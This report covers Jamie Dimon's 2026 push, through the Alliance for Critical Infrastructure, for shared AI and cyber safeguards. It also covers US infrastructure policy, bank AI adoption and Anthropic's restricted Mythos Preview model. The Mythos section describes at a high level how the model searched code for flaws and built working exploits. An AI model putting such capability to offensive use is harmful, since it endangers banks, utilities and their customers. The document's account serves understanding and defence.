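# Jamie Dimon's Push for Shared AI Safeguards Among American Companies

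## Background: how American infrastructure companies came to organize their own defense

Jamie Dimon is the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States. In July 2026 he began calling the heads of other large American companies to recruit them to a joint effort on the risks of artificial intelligence. He wanted them to develop a shared understanding of how companies were using AI, what could go wrong and what safeguards they needed, and to work through those questions with federal regulators, according to a Reuters report relayed in InvestmentNews' *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (2026). He built the effort on the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI), a non-profit security group that JPMorgan had helped to found five months earlier. JPMorgan had reason to lead because a bank cannot settle payments without electricity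 and a data connection, so its own defenses protect it only as long as its power and telephone companies keep running. It was also well placed to do so because Ben Flatgard, who leads the bank's cybersecurity policy, was chairing ACI that spring.

JPMorgan is a deployer of AI, a company that uses AI models in its business. Developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, build the models. Most of the companies that Dimon and ACI approached are also deployers. They include utilities, airlines and railroads, according to Private Banker International's *Jamie Dimon contacts US companies on AI adoption*. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. An AI agent is a system that takes actions by itself, such as running programs or making payments, rather than only answering questions.

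When the founders planned ACI, they were worried about how much their industries depended on one another and about the federal government reducing its help, rather than about AI.

### Sixteen sectors and the bodies that look after them

In 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks, Congress legally defined critical infrastructure as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to ..." that losing them would do serious damage to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Presidential directives divide it into 16 sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). These include power, water, finance, communications, transport, dams, food and chemicals. Private companies own and run most of this infrastructure. At ACI's launch, Mastercard's security chief, Michael Lashlee, put their share at nearly 85 percent.

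The definition has been hard to apply. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had a list of 160 key assets in 2003. By 2006 the list had grown to 77,069, because states had sent in whatever they thought should count, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations individually. A separate, stricter list had 1,404 assets in May 2021, but officials and companies told Congress's auditors that it, too, was of little use. Part of the difficulty is surely that such lists contain very little about how the assets depend on each other. Federal policy has moved unevenly from guarding particular assets toward keeping services running when some assets fail.

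Several bodies share the work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created inside DHS in 2018, is the national coordinator. It helps operators defend themselves, mostly through free services and advice, and works with a lead agency for each sector, such as the Treasury for finance, the Department of Energy for power, and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. Every sector also has a government coordinating council, made up of public agencies, and a sector coordinating council, made up of companies and trade associations. The two councils have met together to discuss plans and policy.

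Companies in a sector exchange day-to-day warnings about threats through their Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). The centers also keep operations rooms and run exercises, and their national council listed 24 of them in July 2025. If a bank's security staff find a new kind of malware on a Tuesday night, other banks hear of it by Wednesday through the financial ISAC. Banks go to the coordinating council instead when they want the Treasury to plan differently for a week without electricity.

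Nearly all of these bodies work within one sector. A cross-sector council also existed, made up of the chairs and vice chairs of the sector councils, but the companies that later founded ACI still thought the sectors planned too separately.

### Why rivals are careful about what they share

Companies in the same sector are usually competitors, and American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts can treat an exchange of sensitive business information as evidence of such an agreement. If five banks all buy software from a supplier with poor security, any one of them may drop the supplier, but if they agree to drop it together, the supplier may have grounds to sue over a group boycott, even if the banks acted only out of caution. Discussing what each company spends on security, or what terms it gets from a cloud provider, carries a similar risk.

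Companies may also keep quiet because a weakness they describe to a friendly official could reach a less friendly regulator. In a 2019 study cited by the Congressional Research Service, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, found that owners may withhold information because they fear having to pay for repairs once others know about the problem. It also warned of free riders, companies that benefit from the information others share without contributing any.

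Two legal arrangements eased these worries. One was the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which DHS set up in 2006 as an umbrella for the coordinating councils. CIPAC exempted the councils from a federal law that normally requires advisory committees to meet in the open and keep public records. A utility's security chief could therefore describe an unrepaired flaw to officials and other companies without it appearing in public minutes that an attacker could read.

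The Congressional Research Service describes CIPAC's exemption from open-meeting rules, but accounts differ on what else CIPAC gave its members. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that it also let industry leaders meet officials "without antitrust concerns", and others in the industry mention liability protections. The exemption was probably the main legal benefit, and companies were probably also somewhat reassured by meeting at the government's invitation with officials present.

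The other arrangement is a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits over sharing cyber threat data and exempts competitors from antitrust law when they exchange such data for defensive purposes. A bank can send a rival the technical details that identify an attack, but the law does not clearly protect a joint decision about which suppliers to use.

Even this protection is now precarious. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November and then extended it for the 2026 fiscal year. A stopgap now extends it only until December 11, 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries want it renewed through 2035. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes their attempt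 to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The obstacle is in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

### The Tri-Sector group

ACI's predecessor had close ties to the government from the start. At a summit in July 2018, Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen presented a "tri-sector model" to bring together electric utilities, banks and communications companies. It was to be the first project of a new federal center for cross-sector risk, according to an account on the legal site Mondaq. By that November, the Tri-Sector Executive Working Group had a charter. Its members were senior people from the three industries and officials from Homeland Security, the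 Treasury and the Department of Energy.

CISA's fact sheet *National Risk Management Center* (2018) lists what the group had begun to do. It was writing playbooks for risks that cross sector lines and trying to understand systemic risk, which can bring down a whole system and not just one firm. It was also helping to direct "intelligence collection requirements", which gave the companies some influence, not easily replaced by a purely private group, over what American intelligence agencies looked for.

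ACI says the Tri-Sector group has worked together for "over a decade," but the group's charter dates only from 2018. The founders may be counting earlier contacts. Utilities had been working with the Energy Department on grid security since the Obama administration, and banks and telephone companies joined them later, according to the Washington Examiner's *Energy Department probes 'gaps' in cyberattack plan*.

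The group's leaders helped shape the recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had chartered to rethink national cyber strategy. But the group's members were not satisfied. "We still weren't getting to the cross-sector component," Michele Guido, now ACI's executive director and a security policy director at the energy company Southern Company, told Cybersecurity Dive. Flatgard said the best-equipped companies had become very good inside their own silos.

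### What changed in Washington in 2025

That complaint was years old when the second Trump administration took office. What the administration then did gave it urgency.

By June 2025, CISA had lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff (Geller, 2025, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*). Its acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire about 300 people in 2026, and in September some 250 prospective recruits were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). But the agency was also rolling back services for infrastructure operators (Alger, 2026, *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*). It is not well known how much the losses have weakened CISA, and in August 2026 Democratic members of Congress asked the government's auditors to find out. They complained that the cuts had come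 just as adversaries were "accelerating attacks against critical infrastructure" (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

The administration then cut back the partnerships. On March 6, 2025, it canceled funding for the Multi-State ISAC, which passes threat warnings to state and local governments, removing half of the group's operating budget for the rest of the fiscal year. On March 13, DHS ended CIPAC. A few days later, President Trump signed an order asking states and localities to take more responsibility for preparedness. The administration argued that CIPAC had not been flexible enough for modern threats, and it holds that state and local governments are best placed to manage resilience. Operators have tended to reply that a town's water department cannot defend itself against a foreign intelligence service.

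The sector councils are private bodies and can go on meeting without CIPAC, but they lost the assurance of confidentiality when it ended. Several industry representatives told Cybersecurity Dive that their sectors had therefore stopped discussing some sensitive matters with the government.

In February 2026 the Tri-Sector companies turned their group into a non-profit organization that could recruit members of its own. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure named nine founders:

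- from finance, AIG, JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard;
- from communications, AT&T and Lumen Technologies;
- from energy, Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison, Southern Company and Xcel Energy.

Tom Fanning, who chaired its executive committee, called the new body "a strategic shift toward an industry-led model of national resilience." The launch statement doesn't criticize the administration, but Cybersecurity Dive inferred by "reading between the lines" that the cuts were a motive, and Guido came close to confirming this when she spoke of "a changing landscape". The founders had wanted to work across sectors for years, and the cuts probably persuaded them to stop waiting for the government to arrange it.

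### The four-part strategy

By May 2026 ACI had a plan for the following 18 months. It had four parts, which Guido and Flatgard described to Cybersecurity Dive.

ACI's first aim was to map how sectors depend on one another. Each industry has emergency plans, Guido said, "but no plans really come together". ACI planned to publish a paper on how each sector operates and how several can work together, and to study technologies that many industries rely on without noticing, such as GPS satellites and undersea cables.

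A hypothetical case shows what such a map is for. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down the control systems of the utility that serves a large city. Mobile towers and telephone exchanges switch to batteries, and the bigger sites to diesel generators, which keep the network running for some hours. As the batteries and fuel run down, coverage shrinks and shops begin to lose their data links. A card terminal normally needs approval from the customer's bank before a sale goes through, so the many shops without power or a connection can't take cards, even though the bank's own data center, perhaps a thousand miles away, is working normally. Customers can't withdraw cash instead, because the cash machines are down too.

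The failure then starts to prolong itself. The utility's repair crews need mobile phones to coordinate, and the telephone company needs diesel from depots whose pumps run on electricity. Each of the three companies may have had a sensible plan, but nobody had compared the plans. The utility counted on working phones, the telephone company on fuel deliveries, and the bank on people being able to pay as long as its computers were up.

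*Smart & Safe* (2019), the National Governors Association's guide to cybersecurity for the electric sector, points out that water, communications and transportation all rely on power. Real failures have spread through this kind of dependence. The Congressional Research Service recounts that in January 2019, a small rural station that pumped natural gas in Michigan caught fire on the year's coldest day. Gas ran so short that the governor sent an emergency alert asking residents to turn down their thermostats, and carmakers had to stop production for a time. No attacker was involved, and the company's own inquiry found that it had maintained the equipment properly and that high winds had made a routine venting of gas dangerous.

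CISA has come to share this view. In November 2026 it picked about 100 especially vital companies for talks on hardening their systems, but Andersen said the list could not stop there in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026). If a port matters, he said, the agency must talk to the port operator, then its energy provider, then its telecommunications provider, and so on.

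The second part of ACI's strategy dealt with what its leaders call a "polycrisis", several physical and digital emergencies at once. Guido gave the example of a natural disaster striking a region at the same time as a major cyberattack. The Tri-Sector group had rehearsed such combinations in its annual exercises, and members had found that hurricane plans were not much help. A hurricane hits a limited area, so companies elsewhere can send crews and equipment. In a polycrisis, those crews are busy with emergencies of their own.

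ACI wanted a national protocol that would settle in advance who decides what. "We have continuity of government," Guido said, "but what does continuity of critical infrastructure look like?" In the imagined city, someone has to choose whether the next generator goes to a telephone exchange or a water plant, and it is not currently obvious who. ACI was also working with CISA to add cooperation between sectors to the agency's cyber incident playbooks, and was considering regional trials in which water plants, health clinics and military bases would go through the same exercise.

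The other two parts received much less detail. One was operational support to the government against hostile actors, including wider sharing of information. The other was advice to policymakers on laws and regulation, which was not part of the mission ACI had announced in February. Outsiders might watch this advisory work most closely, since the companies advising on infrastructure rules will also have to pay to comply with them.

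ACI's leaders did not want a large organization at this stage. They planned to choose a limited number of operators with the resources to contribute, and to consult small utilities without necessarily admitting them. Flatgard thought ACI could learn from the small utilities, saying that some might be "less sophisticated in cyber" but most were very good at handling a crisis.

### Doubts, and what the founders answered

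Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of the Health-ISAC, which serves hospitals and other health organizations, worried about duplication. He told Cybersecurity Dive that the ISACs already supply threat intelligence and know their own sectors, and that going around them "would risk confusion for operators." A hospital that receives two warnings with different advice about the same attack may be worse off than if it had received only one.

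Flatgard answered that ACI did not want to duplicate the sectors' existing work, and that it had been talking to ISACs and coordinating councils to reassure them. The division is reasonable on paper, with ISACs passing on warnings within a sector and ACI studying what happens between sectors. But ACI's third aim included more information sharing, which is the ISACs' job. In May, his answer was a statement of good intentions that nobody could yet test.

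Brian Harrell, a former assistant director at CISA, favored companies organizing themselves and thought the country would have dangerous blind spots if they did not. He also thought an independent alliance might move faster than a federal agency. But without federal oversight, he said, such groups "lack the sovereign intelligence feeds and antitrust immunity that once anchored their operations." A private group can pool what its members see on their own networks, but it cannot intercept a foreign government's communications or exempt itself from antitrust law.

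The founders more or less conceded this. "We need the government's help to be successful," Flatgard said. Guido wanted a replacement for CIPAC but said ACI had to "keep marching forward" in the meantime.

Seven weeks later, on July 1, 2026, DHS published a notice creating a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CISA presented it as a version of CIPAC that applies lessons learned and includes more participants, in a statement that HSToday ran as *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*. ANCHOR-CI keeps the sector councils and adds others for regions, for industries that span several sectors, and for problems that cross sector lines. Its meetings are again exempt from the open-meetings law, as CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical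 infrastructure cybersecurity* confirmed from the notice. A source told CyberScoop that the new homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, sympathized with operators who felt abandoned by the department.

This only partly meets Harrell's objection. Companies and officials can talk in private again, which should help them share intelligence. But the notice does not restore the liability protections that companies associate with CIPAC, according to Smart Cities Dive. Weiss said the government still had to deal with "the legal exposures that often prevent companies from sharing information". Jennifer Lyn Walker of the WaterISAC shared that concern and was also concerned that ANCHOR-CI runs for only two years at a time, though DHS can renew it without limit.

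Sector councils used to choose their own members and leaders. Now CISA must approve both, and it can appoint more members as it sees fit. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official who runs a cross-sector group, welcomed the new councils' wider scope but wondered whether companies would speak as candidly under closer federal control. Many of the working rules were still to come. A group like ACI might find a place among the new cross-sector councils, but it would need CISA's consent and would still lack the legal protection Harrell had in mind.

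Hardly any of this early argument was about AI. The term does not appear in ACI's launch statement of February 2026. Cybersecurity Dive's long report of May mentions it once, in a passage about the undersea cables that connect data centers, even though Anthropic had by then shown the first of its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding flaws in software. DHS had also closed its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board when it ended CIPAC in 2025. By September 29, 2026, with Dimon as chair, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) had put addressing the cyber risk from large language models at the top of its list of aims.

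## April to July 2026: a new AI model changes how banks see cyber risk

On April 7, 2026, when ACI was two months old, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. It was a general-purpose language model like its predecessors, but Anthropic's staff had found that it could break into software better than all but the most skilled people. The announcement probably did more than anything else to turn AI from a minor part of the infrastructure companies' plans into a top priority. Much of the worry was about timing. Companies had always needed days or weeks to repair faulty software, and until then they had usually had that much time.

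### From a flaw to a working attack

All large programs contain mistakes. A few are vulnerabilities, meaning someone could use them to crash the program, read its data or take it over. Many vulnerabilities go unnoticed for years because few people have the skill to find them.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to look for security flaws. They put a program and its source code on a system with no internet connection and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a flaw. The model read the code, guessed where it might go wrong, and ran the program to test the guess. It repeated this until it gave up or had a flaw it could demonstrate.

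A large program may have thousands of files, so the researchers first had the model rate each one from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain flaws. A file that only lists fixed values gets a 1, while a file that handles data from the internet might get a 5. Many copies of the model then worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the highest rated. Another copy read their reports and threw out the trivial ones. Human specialists checked the most serious flaws before anyone contacted the people who maintain the software.

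For 27 years, OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, contained a flaw that let a stranger crash a machine remotely. The flaw came from two small mistakes. The program did not fully check one of its inputs, which was normally harmless, but another part of the program worked only if a certain situation never arose, and the wrong input could cause it. A person reading either piece of code alone would have had little reason to worry. The search that found the flaw took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings.

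To take advantage of a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, a working way to turn the program's misbehavior into something useful, such as control of the machine. Building an exploit is often harder than finding the vulnerability, because modern systems have several layers of defense and an attacker may have to combine several flaws to get through them. Mythos Preview sometimes failed at this step. For example, it found a flaw in the kind of software that keeps a cloud provider's customers separate from one another, but it could not build a working exploit.

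Even so, Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits than Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. The older model had found flaws in part of the Firefox browser but had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers reran the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched those flaws, so the exploits posed no danger to people with an up-to-date browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to build exploits as one of the main reasons for not releasing it generally.

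The model gained these skills through general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, without Anthropic training it specifically for them. Other developers' models were therefore likely to gain the same skills, even if the developers weren't aiming for them.

### Why the date of the patch decides who gets hurt

A patch protects only the computers that install it. It also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can often compare the new code with the old. Users then need to install the patch before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could build exploits for known flaws that were not yet widely patched, which makes attackers faster.

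Suppose the maintainers of some widely used software release a patch on the morning of July 6, 2026. One bank installs it everywhere by evening, while another tests it, schedules the work and finishes on July 20. The extra two weeks matter only if an attacker has a working exploit before the second bank finishes.

| How the attacker gets the exploit | Exploit ready | Exposure of the bank that patches in hours | Exposure of the bank that patches in two weeks |
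|---|---|---|---|
| Works from the patch by hand | July 27 | None | None |
| Works from the patch with a capable model | July 7 | None | 13 days |
| Found the flaw before the maintainers did | June 29 | 7 days | 21 days |

When attackers worked by hand, the slower bank could be safe because it finished a week before the exploit existed. If a model produces the exploit overnight, the same bank, working at the same pace, is open to attack for 13 days. Its customers may lose money or access to their accounts, and companies that rely on its payments may suffer too.

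Even the quick bank is vulnerable if the attacker found the flaw first, because it has no patch to install until July 6. To be protected, it would have needed a defender to find the flaw before the attacker did. This is the main argument for giving defenders the best models before anyone else.

The dates are invented, but Dimon described the same change in May. He said people used to have "a week or two" to install a patch, and "now you say it's got to be like minutes" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question about whether the AI cyber*).

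Few banks can patch their systems within minutes, or even hours. JPMorgan moves nearly $12 trillion a day, as Dimon wrote in his *Chairman and CEO Letter to Shareholders* (2026). A bad update can stop payments just as an attack can, so a bank tests a patch before installing it and may wait for a night or weekend when it can take the system down. Old systems make this slower. A decades-old program may work only with an old version of another program, so updating the second means rewriting the first, and the people who wrote it may have retired. Evident noted in *Much ado about Mythos* that big banks were still simplifying their systems and, until they finished, would have to spend time working out which suppliers connected to what.

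Open-source code, which anyone may use for free, causes a different delay. Banks use a lot of it, both directly and inside products they buy. To fix a flaw, a bank has to wait for the code's maintainers, who are sometimes a handful of volunteers, to write or accept a fix. The bank must then find every copy it has, including copies inside products that only the supplier can update. Because banks use much of the same code, a single flaw can threaten all of them in the same week.

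Dimon said in May that JPMorgan could probably handle the vulnerabilities in its own applications in "a year or so", according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*. He thought the big banks should work together to patch the open-source programs they all use. Even as rivals, they had a selfish reason to cooperate, since each needed the same repairs and none would gain much by making them alone.

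### Project Glasswing and JPMorgan's place in it

By the day of the announcement, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, so Anthropic could publish details of only a few. For some of the others, it released digital fingerprints of its reports, which will let readers confirm later that it had the findings in April. It promised to publish those reports within 135 days of telling the maintainers about the flaws.

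Specialists checked 198 of the model's reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's in 89 percent of cases and were within one grade in 98 percent. This is fairly good evidence that the long unpublished list was not mostly false alarms, although the specialists were Anthropic's contractors.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program that gave the model to defenders first. The 11 launch partners were mostly technology and security companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. JPMorgan was the only bank. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, which provided some help to the maintainers who would have to write the patches.

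JPMorgan was to use the model in its own defensive work and, like the other partners, share what it learned as far as it could. David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, said that month that his bank had the model too. Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public agencies might eventually be best suited to run such work. ACI roughly fits that description, although Anthropic did not name it.

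JPMorgan is also a customer of Anthropic. In May, Lichtenberg described the bank as a new partner of the company and noted that Anthropic saw finance as both a key market and a way to reach customers in other industries. Dimon therefore speaks about Mythos as the head of a bank that buys from Anthropic and got the model before nearly all of its competitors.

By July Anthropic had given Japan's largest banks access to the model and added 150 organizations in 15 countries to Glasswing, according to FStech's *Jamie Dimon likens Claude Mythos risks to giving civilians ‘ballistic missiles’*. But many European and British banks were still waiting for access. Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Britain's Starling Bank, told Reuters that the main banks with access in Britain were local operations of American lenders.

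### The meeting at the Treasury

On the same day as the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the chief executives of some of the largest banks, including Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, to the Treasury at short notice. Dimon could not attend. According to anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the officials wanted to make sure that the banks knew about the risks from Mythos, and from similar models that might follow, and were taking precautions.

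Regulators class all the banks they summoned as systemically important, which means that the stability of the global financial system depends partly on theirs. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Fed chair Powell's presence as a sign that the meeting was about financial stability and not about the Trump administration's court fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply-chain risk.

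People involved described the meeting in different tones. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed it on Fox News and spoke of "a sense of urgency". Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him saying that the bankers were in town that day anyway and that it was appropriate for Bessent to brief them. Solomon told investors that the same group had gone to the Treasury to discuss cyber risk before, and that the focus was not new. It seems less likely that officials routinely hold such a meeting about a single company's product on the day it comes out, though meetings on cyber risk in general may well be routine.

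Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision and had said it was in discussions with the government.

The briefing was private. In response to it, *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a legal commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation, proposed a procedure for such meetings. The briefing was also for banks, and Bloomberg's account mentions no utility or telephone company.

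### What Dimon said, and what he was arguing for

In the week before Mythos was announced, Dimon gave an interview to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which reported that he had already been briefed on the model. He said AI agents made cyber risk "far worse". He also said business had "made a mistake in not getting more involved earlier" in the country's problems. He was talking about much more than AI, but in hindsight the remark seems to foreshadow his telephone calls that summer.

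Dimon's letter to shareholders, dated April 6, was calmer. Cyber risk came last in a list of large risks that began with wars and government debt. "I have to mention this because it remains one of our biggest risks," he wrote, adding that AI would "almost surely" make it worse. In a separate passage on AI, he called such dangers manageable if companies, regulators and governments prepared for them. He warned against regulating away useful innovation after the first serious incident, but also against failing to learn from it. He didn't mention Mythos in either passage.

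JPMorgan held its quarterly earnings call on April 14, a week after the announcement. Dimon said the bank was testing Mythos and that the model did reveal more vulnerabilities. But he assured investors that JPMorgan was "very well protected", with top experts and constant contact with the government, remarks that Cybersecurity Dive also reported. American Banker later wrote that he had played down the danger on this call. That seems a fair description of what he said about JPMorgan, but he was less reassuring about everyone else. AI had "made it worse, it's made it harder," he said, according to Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs on Anthropic's Mythos, AI cyber risks*. He said banks as a group were rather well protected, but "that doesn't mean everything that banks rely on is that well protected."

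Evident read that last remark as a message to suppliers. About a year earlier, Pat Opet, the bank's security chief, had published an open letter telling software and AI vendors to stop putting speed ahead of security. Dimon's remark applies equally to power and telephone companies, and it was the closest he came that spring to explaining the reasoning behind ACI.

In Oslo at the end of April, Dimon named cyber as his top concern, according to Fortune (2026). On May 5 he appeared on stage with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the first time, at an event the company held in New York. The moderator asked whether the "freakout" over AI-enabled attacks was warranted. "Cyber is our biggest risk," Dimon answered. A month earlier he had written that it was one of the biggest. He called the danger from Mythos "very high risk". Lichtenberg thought both men had dodged the question by moving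 so quickly to solutions and timetables.

Dimon argued that day that companies needed time to study such a model and make plans before it spread. American Banker interpreted one of his sentences as praise for Anthropic's decision to hold the model back. Banking Dive interpreted the same sentence as a call for Anthropic to release more details, but had to add words in brackets to support that reading. Dimon was probably praising Anthropic.

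Amodei guessed that other AI companies were one to three months behind Anthropic and Chinese models perhaps six to twelve, so the world had about that long to fix the vulnerabilities Mythos had found. He put the total at tens of thousands, including nearly 300 in Firefox, where the previous model had found 20 or 30 (reports differ). Dimon expected his bank's repairs to take a "year or so". If both men were right, the largest bank in the country might still be repairing its own applications when Chinese models caught up. Lichtenberg pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already done almost as well as Mythos in a British government test of complete cyber attacks.

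Neither man wanted an agency to approve AI models before release, the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Amodei said the existing arrangement, in which officials and companies improvised, "almost mimics regulation" but was not consistent. Dimon complained about having "eight regulators asking us the same damn questions every day." A shared industry effort that dealt with regulators collectively would presumably suit him.

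Dimon made his best-known remark in mid-July at the Pennsylvania Defense and Innovation Summit, on a panel with President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. By then, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its strongest models on June 12, and Anthropic had restored them on July 1. Dimon defended the official limits on Mythos, saying they were there to know that the release was under control, "because you're giving ballistic missiles to individuals with Mythos basically". He rejected the suspicion that they were meant to keep small banks from getting the model. Quartz (2026) reported that he also thought the government was now on top of the issue.

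The comparison to a ballistic missile is a reasonable argument for controlled release, but it leaves out that the model can also be used to repair software. JPMorgan was using Mythos this way, while a small bank without access had to wait for others to find the flaws in its software. The limits therefore hurt that small bank much more than they hurt Dimon's.

### Was the alarm exaggerated?

Some observers thought people should calm down. Mohammad Ahmad took a milder line in an article for The Conversation, which West Virginia University summarized under the title *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat, but it doesn't rewrite the rules* (2026). Others pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that no catastrophe had followed its release.

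In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the same trend. Some of those who had found the two models equal had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Others had used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

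The skeptics have a better case on the model's ability to find flaws. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The rise may reflect the great deal of searching that Glasswing paid for as well as a much better model, since older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a very heavily audited open-source project, had already scanned its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found issues at a more advanced level than the earlier tools.

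Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and that if they became widely available, companies would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. I think the same applies to banks, whose problem is more how quickly attackers can exploit flaws than how many flaws there are.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to sound the alarm. A company known for the most dangerous model is also known for the most capable one, and the May event followed several days of announcements aimed at Wall Street. But giving up general sales of its best model for a time was an expensive way to get publicity. Some people with no stake in the program also thought Anthropic had acted sensibly, including the developer Simon Willison, who wrote *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Attackers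 were already using weaker models. According to Fortune, Anthropic reported that in September 2025 it had caught what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 targets, with a few successes.

The best check on Anthropic's account came from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found the model more capable than earlier ones, with a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. But it could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The institute recommended ordinary precautions, namely regular patching, strong access controls, secure settings and thorough logs. The Decoder noted that comparable models were probably not far behind, and Anthropic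 itself released a modestly stronger one, Mythos 5, in June. These findings are more reassuring for JPMorgan, which has the staff to follow the institute's advice, than for a small water utility with old equipment and no night staff.

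## Mid-2026: how far banks had taken AI into daily work

While security teams at the largest banks used Mythos to look for flaws, most of their colleagues had AI tools for ordinary office work. The banks described this use to investors along with their second-quarter results in July 2026, the month Dimon began his calls. The figures were large but mostly counted people and projects, so they are a poor guide to how much work the tools did or how much trouble a faulty one could cause.

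### What the banks counted

Dimon told analysts that JPMorgan had "almost 1,000 use cases today", according to Statementdog's *摩根大通 (JPM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a bilingual transcript of the bank's second-quarter earnings call. A use case is one approved application of AI inside a company, such as screening card payments for fraud. He said about 50 were really important, in areas including risk, fraud, marketing, hedging, finding new clients, taking notes and reading documents. He also said it was all "kind of just starting".

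He didn't say how many of the thousand were running. InvestmentNews called them "live", while PYMNTS's *Dimon Says AI Will Make Banking Better and Tougher* described them as "under development". Some were certainly running. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan’s Dimon Positions AI as Competitive Banking Battleground* reported that the bank's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, had said in February that it had doubled its use cases in production. The number matters because a bank with a thousand working systems has far more to supervise than one with a few hundred and many more planned.

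Use cases vary widely in size. A tool that tidies meeting notes for a team of ten and a system that checks every card payment each count as one. Banks also have no common definition of a use case. One bank might list "document reading" once, while another lists loan contracts, leases and tax forms separately. Comparing JPMorgan's thousand use cases with Bank of America's three hundred therefore can't show which bank relies more on AI.

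Bank of America gave investors the most detail. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said more than 200,000 employees could use AI tools and that they wrote more than 400,000 prompts a day. The bank had 211,304 employees at the end of June, according to Morningstar's *Bank of America's stock reverses premarket decline*, so nearly everyone had access.

That works out to about two prompts per person per day, which is not many for a tool that is supposed to change how people work. Use may also vary widely among employees. If 20,000 of them wrote 20 prompts each, they would account for all 400,000, even if the other 180,000 wrote none. But prompt counts are a bad measure of some of the heaviest uses. A programmer can give an AI agent one instruction that takes an hour to carry out, and a fraud model scores payments all day without any prompts.

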